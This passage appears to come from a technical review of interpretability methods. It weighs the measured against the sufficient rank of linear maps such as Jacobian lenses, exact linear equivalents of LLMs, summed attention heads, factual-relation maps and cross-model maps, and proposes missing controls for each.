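The study suggests that the rank may be low in the early layers because they hold little that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to detect what they hold. A few prompts with unusually large Jacobians could also dominate the average and make it look low-dimensional. Taking the median over prompts instead of the mean gave similar readouts, and repeating the dimension count with the median would help test this explanation.

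Distance from the output may also matter. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to models that reuse their layers, including Ouro-2.6B, which runs its input through the same 48 layers four times. They measured each Jacobian's size on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. Close to the target layer, Jacobians for single prompts measured 1.3 to 1.5, and one layer away the average Jacobian across prompts measured 1.24. When the lens spanned more than one loop, the average shrank to between 0.13 and 0.3, because responses in different prompts pointed in different directions and cancelled. A few directions with consistent responses survived the averaging.

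An early-layer lens could therefore have a low effective rank even if the Jacobian for each prompt had a high one. Measuring the effective rank of single-prompt Jacobians at the same layers would show whether this is the case.

The surviving directions can be enough for some purposes. Wang and Reid tested a lens spanning 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The lens's top prediction matched the model's output only 2% of the time on general text, but the lens carried the unstated concept "Italy" to the target layer. In Ouro, a map from one loop to the next had better overall statistics but lost the concept. This was a single riddle, but it clearly shows that a map's size can be a poor guide to what it carries.

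*Verbalizable Representations* estimates that only about 25 token vectors are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Different contexts use different vectors, so the whole set can span most of the residual stream. The lens can therefore have high rank even if each computation uses few directions. Truncating the lens to its 25 strongest directions would not be equivalent to keeping the 25 or so vectors active at a given position.

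### Good readouts from few prompts

The lens for Sonnet 4.5 beat two other kinds of lens with as few as 10 prompts. But a readout can work well even when most of the matrix is noise, so the lens's weak singular values may not have converged by then.

For example, suppose that in Ouro the Jacobian for a single prompt has a size of 1.4 and the average over unlimited prompts has a size of 0.2, on the scale above. The squared sizes are about 1.96 and 0.04, so a single prompt's deviation from the average has a squared size of about 1.92. Averaging 10 prompts reduces this to 0.19, which is still almost five times the squared size of the true average. Noise would then account for more than 80% of the 10-prompt matrix's squared size.

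But the noise is spread over thousands of directions. If the true average responds to a concept with a strength of 1, the squared overlap between the concept's estimated and true directions is about 1/(1 + 0.19), or 0.84. For an ordinary direction with a squared strength of 0.04, the squared overlap is only 0.17. A test for well-represented concepts would succeed even though the tail of the spectrum would be almost entirely noise. With 1,000 prompts, the squared overlap for the ordinary direction would rise to about 0.95.

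These figures are based on the assumption that single-prompt Jacobians are as large over long spans as over short ones. If the Jacobians shrink as the span grows, the noise would be smaller.

A readout score can also stop improving for other reasons, even while it is still poor. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, refitting the Jacobian lens to 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the results, and the lens still ranked the correct answer worse than the logit lens did, which applies the unembedding directly. *Verbalizable Representations* also found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 result doesn't necessarily contradict the original claims about intermediate concepts.

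Wang and Reid measured convergence by how much the running average was still changing. After 1,000 prompts, the change was at most 1.6% for their lenses on Huginn-0125, another looped model, and about 0.5% for a Qwen lens. If these figures are the change from the last prompt alone, the error of the average could be as large as 51% of its size for Huginn and 16% for Qwen. If they are the change over the last hundred prompts, the errors would be at most about 5% and 1.5%. Researchers therefore need to report the number of prompts a convergence figure covers.

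Two of the Huginn lenses, fitted separately to different repetitions of the same layers, had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. This is good evidence that the repetitions perform the same average computation. It is weaker evidence that the matrices had converged, because both fits used the same 1,000 prompts. If the repeated layers respond to a given prompt in the same way each time, the two averages share their sampling error as well as their true part. Fitting the lenses to separate prompts would test for convergence.

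Ostrow and colleagues ran a more informative test of the strongest directions. They used 512 Wikipedia articles to fit lenses for four language models, took each lens's top 50 input directions, and measured the models' responses along them in 80 other passages, including news, dialogue, poems, contracts and recipes. The responses were more consistent than those along random directions, and consistency fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. The comparison with random directions is necessary because the average of 80 unrelated responses still has about 11% of the length of a single response.

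The top 50 directions thus contain real structure that carries over to new kinds of text. These models have between 2,304 and 5,120 dimensions, so the test covers at most about 2% of the directions. Separately, Ostrow and colleagues discarded all singular values after the hundredth because they might be noisy. The held-out test could also cover groups of weaker directions if it used signed products instead of lengths, since noise would then average to zero.

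Random probing can make the tail even less reliable. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates a Jacobian lens with random Gaussian vectors. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 independent probes of this kind would leave a squared error of about 41% of the squared size of a typical single-prompt Jacobian. Over a long span, where averaging cancels most of the response, that error could be many times larger than the averaged map.

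Some filtering methods change the map as well as remove noise. Yan and colleagues treat the Jacobians at position pairs with weak responses as noise and leave them out. This improves their readouts, but the resulting map is an average over only the selected pairs. A lower rank after filtering therefore would not prove that the discarded directions were estimation error.

### Exact linear equivalents

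A matrix can reproduce a language model's computation almost exactly for a single input, and computing that matrix requires no sampling. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this by freezing the parts of the computation that make it nonlinear. For example, some models use the function x · sigmoid(x) in their feed-forward blocks. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the function is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 gives the linear function 0.881x, which matches the original function at x = 2. The ordinary derivative at that point is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762.

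Golden also freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers. The model's output then equals a sum with one term per input token, each term being a matrix multiplied by that token's embedding. The relative error is about one in a million at ordinary precision, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports errors below 10⁻¹³ at double precision.

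Golden describes the resulting matrices as extremely low-rank. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer falls steadily with depth, while the stable rank of the maps for single layers has a large peak near the end of the model. Estimation noise can't have produced either pattern.

The low stable rank is still weaker evidence than it seems, partly because multiplying many layers together lowers it. Suppose each of ten layers doubles the same direction of a 3,072-dimensional stream and copies all the others. The stable rank of one layer is about 769. The product of all ten stretches that direction by 1,024, so its stable rank is 1.003, even though it has full rank. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the decline comes from depth alone.

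The exact match also doesn't determine the rank. For an input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/|x|² reproduces y exactly, and so do infinitely many other matrices of every rank. The choice of what to freeze determines which one the method finds. Golden notes that the match holds only at that input and that the matrix would be very different at a nearby input.

Golden concludes that a few singular directions can approximate the whole computation. The singular values alone can't establish this, because a direction's contribution also depends on how far the input extends along it. A direct test would be to truncate the matrices and check whether the model still makes the same prediction.

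Golden did show that such a matrix can be useful on other inputs. Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, multiplied the input embeddings of a new prompt by it, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Repeating this with matrices truncated to lower ranks would identify a rank that is sufficient for steering.

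### Summed attention heads

The weights of attention heads provide another map without sampling error. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studied two groups of heads in Llama-2-7B. Concept heads copy the meaning of earlier words, and token heads copy their exact form. Each head's map has rank at most 128, and Feucht and colleagues summed the maps of the 80 strongest heads in each group.

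The sums have full rank, 4,096. The architecture makes this almost automatic, because 80 heads of rank 128 could supply up to 10,240 directions. Full rank is therefore weak evidence of how many directions hold information about concepts.

Feucht and colleagues tested the maps on word analogies, such as whether the vector for Athens minus Greece plus China is closest to the vector for Beijing. Applying the concept map to the raw activations raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. Accuracy held when they truncated the maps to ranks as low as 256, about 6% of the full rank. The measured rank is therefore at least 16 times the sufficient rank, and none of the difference is estimation noise.

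The result depends heavily on the task. In each test, the answer is the nearest neighbour from a limited list of words. One task uses 30 countries and their currencies, or at most 60 word vectors. The differences between 60 vectors span at most 59 dimensions, so a suitable map of rank 59 would preserve every distance between them.

Even a random projection to 256 dimensions would typically change squared distances by only about 9%, which might leave many nearest neighbours the same. Projecting the mapped vectors onto 256 random dimensions would show whether the strongest directions are special. Feucht and colleagues also truncated the sum of all the model's heads, and its accuracy held up, so tolerance of truncation isn't specific to concept or token heads. The comparisons between groups of heads are more convincing, because the concept map did better on meaning and the token map on spelling.

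### Factual relations

Hernandez and colleagues introduced linear maps for factual relations in 2023. For a relation such as a country's capital, the map converts the model's representation of the country into its representation of the capital. They computed the map's matrix by averaging Jacobians, typically over eight examples.

Averaging eight Jacobians reduces the squared size of their individual deviations to one eighth. The averaged matrix can decode many answers correctly even if its weak singular values are mostly error, for the same reason that a Jacobian lens can work with 10 prompts. Decoding also doesn't require many directions. If a relation has 20 possible answers, 19 directions are enough to represent all the differences between them.

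Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map using only its strongest directions to edit an answer. An ordinary inverse would turn a singular value of 0.01 into 100, so the least reliable directions would have the largest effect. The best rank for editing therefore depends on both the relation's true structure and the noise in the estimate. Fitting the map to two separate sets of examples and comparing the results would help distinguish structure from noise.

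### Maps between models

Maps between models can work well for one purpose without showing how many directions the models share. A rank-one map would have been enough to transfer Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction, and Murphy and Brostow's rotations had full rank by construction. Plotting performance on many unrelated concepts against the rank of the map would be more informative.

Such a plot would need to account for another source of noise. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model's representation of a word contains error because the model saw the word a limited number of times in training. They compared language models with text embedding models and found that the representations of common words agree more closely than those of rare words. The pattern fits an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is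 the word's frequency. Rare words may also differ in other ways, such as splitting into more tokens, so frequency might not be the only cause.

If this account is right, collecting more text won't remove the error, because the error belongs to the models themselves. Suppose two models represent the same quantity along some direction, but each adds its own independent error. The best linear map from the first model to the second has the slope

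slope = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance of the first model)

With an error variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8 in a direction with a signal variance of 1 and 0.17 in a direction with a signal variance of 0.05. The spectrum of the fitted map would therefore decline gradually even if the two models stored identical information in every direction.

A million tokens drawn from 5,000 distinct words contain only about 5,000 independent examples of these word errors, however many texts they come from. A regression in a 4,096-dimensional model could fit much of this error. Splitting the data by text would not expose the overfitting, because the same words would appear in both halves, so researchers would also need to hold out words.

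### Early-layer lenses as a case for high rank

The early layers of GPT-2 Small provide some of the best evidence here for a map that needs many directions. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a separate lens at each rank and tested it on held-out text. The average divergence in the first four layers kept falling, from 1.019 at rank 64 to 0.926 at rank 384. Estimation noise would normally make the higher-rank lenses worse on held-out text.

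A high rank may also be needed for a lens on the earliest residual stream, which encodes little more than the current token. The lens must predict the next token mainly from the current one, and many of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens have their own likely successors. A low-rank map can capture broad patterns, such as a noun following an adjective, but specific pairs of words need more directions.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The study's repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 0.04 for early-layer divergence. If each rank varies by that much, the difference of 0.093 is about 1.6 standard errors. Divergence fell steadily across all the ranks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but running more seeds at ranks 64 and 384 would reduce the uncertainty.

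Training speed could also contribute. The correction is a product of two matrices, and Pettyjohn and colleagues kept its scaling factor the same at every rank. With Adam's fixed-size steps, a higher-rank correction can therefore change more in each step. They did not tune the optimiser's settings, so a higher learning rate or longer training might let a rank-64 lens catch up.

A second measure, how often a lens has the same top prediction as the unrestricted lens, exaggerates the need for high rank. The rank-64 lens matched on only 57% of tokens at the first layer and 89% at the final layer. Averaged over all layers, the rank-384 lens matched on only 79%, though its divergence was slightly lower than the unrestricted lens's. Two equally good lenses can therefore disagree often, particularly where the next token is hard to predict. The agreement between two unrestricted lenses with different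 seeds would be a fairer standard than 100%.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 was very different. In roughly the first third of the model, the linear part of a trained lens was effectively the identity, and *Verbalizable Representations* found that nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a constant added to every activation. The learned correction to the identity had almost no effect there, so a rank close to zero was enough. The two models differ greatly in size, and the training methods may differ too. The GPT-2 result is reasonable evidence that lenses for that model's first layers benefit from more than 64 directions, but it may not apply to larger models.

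### Cases and missing controls

| Map | Measured rank | Sufficient rank | Most useful missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lens, GPT-2 Small | Near 768 | About 64 at the final layer, probably more in early layers | Compare corrections from different seeds, and truncate after whitening |
| Jacobian lens, Sonnet 4.5 | Low in the first third, then most of the stream | Unknown | Compare averages over separate sets of prompts |
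| Exact linear equivalents | Low stable rank, falling with depth | Unknown | Truncate and check predictions, and repeat on an untrained network |
| Summed attention heads, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | At most 256 for word analogies | Project onto 256 random dimensions |
| Factual relations | Usually full for an average of Jacobians | Low for editing | Fit to separate sets of examples |
| Maps between models | Full by construction for rotations | One for a single refusal direction | Test many concepts at each rank, using held-out words |
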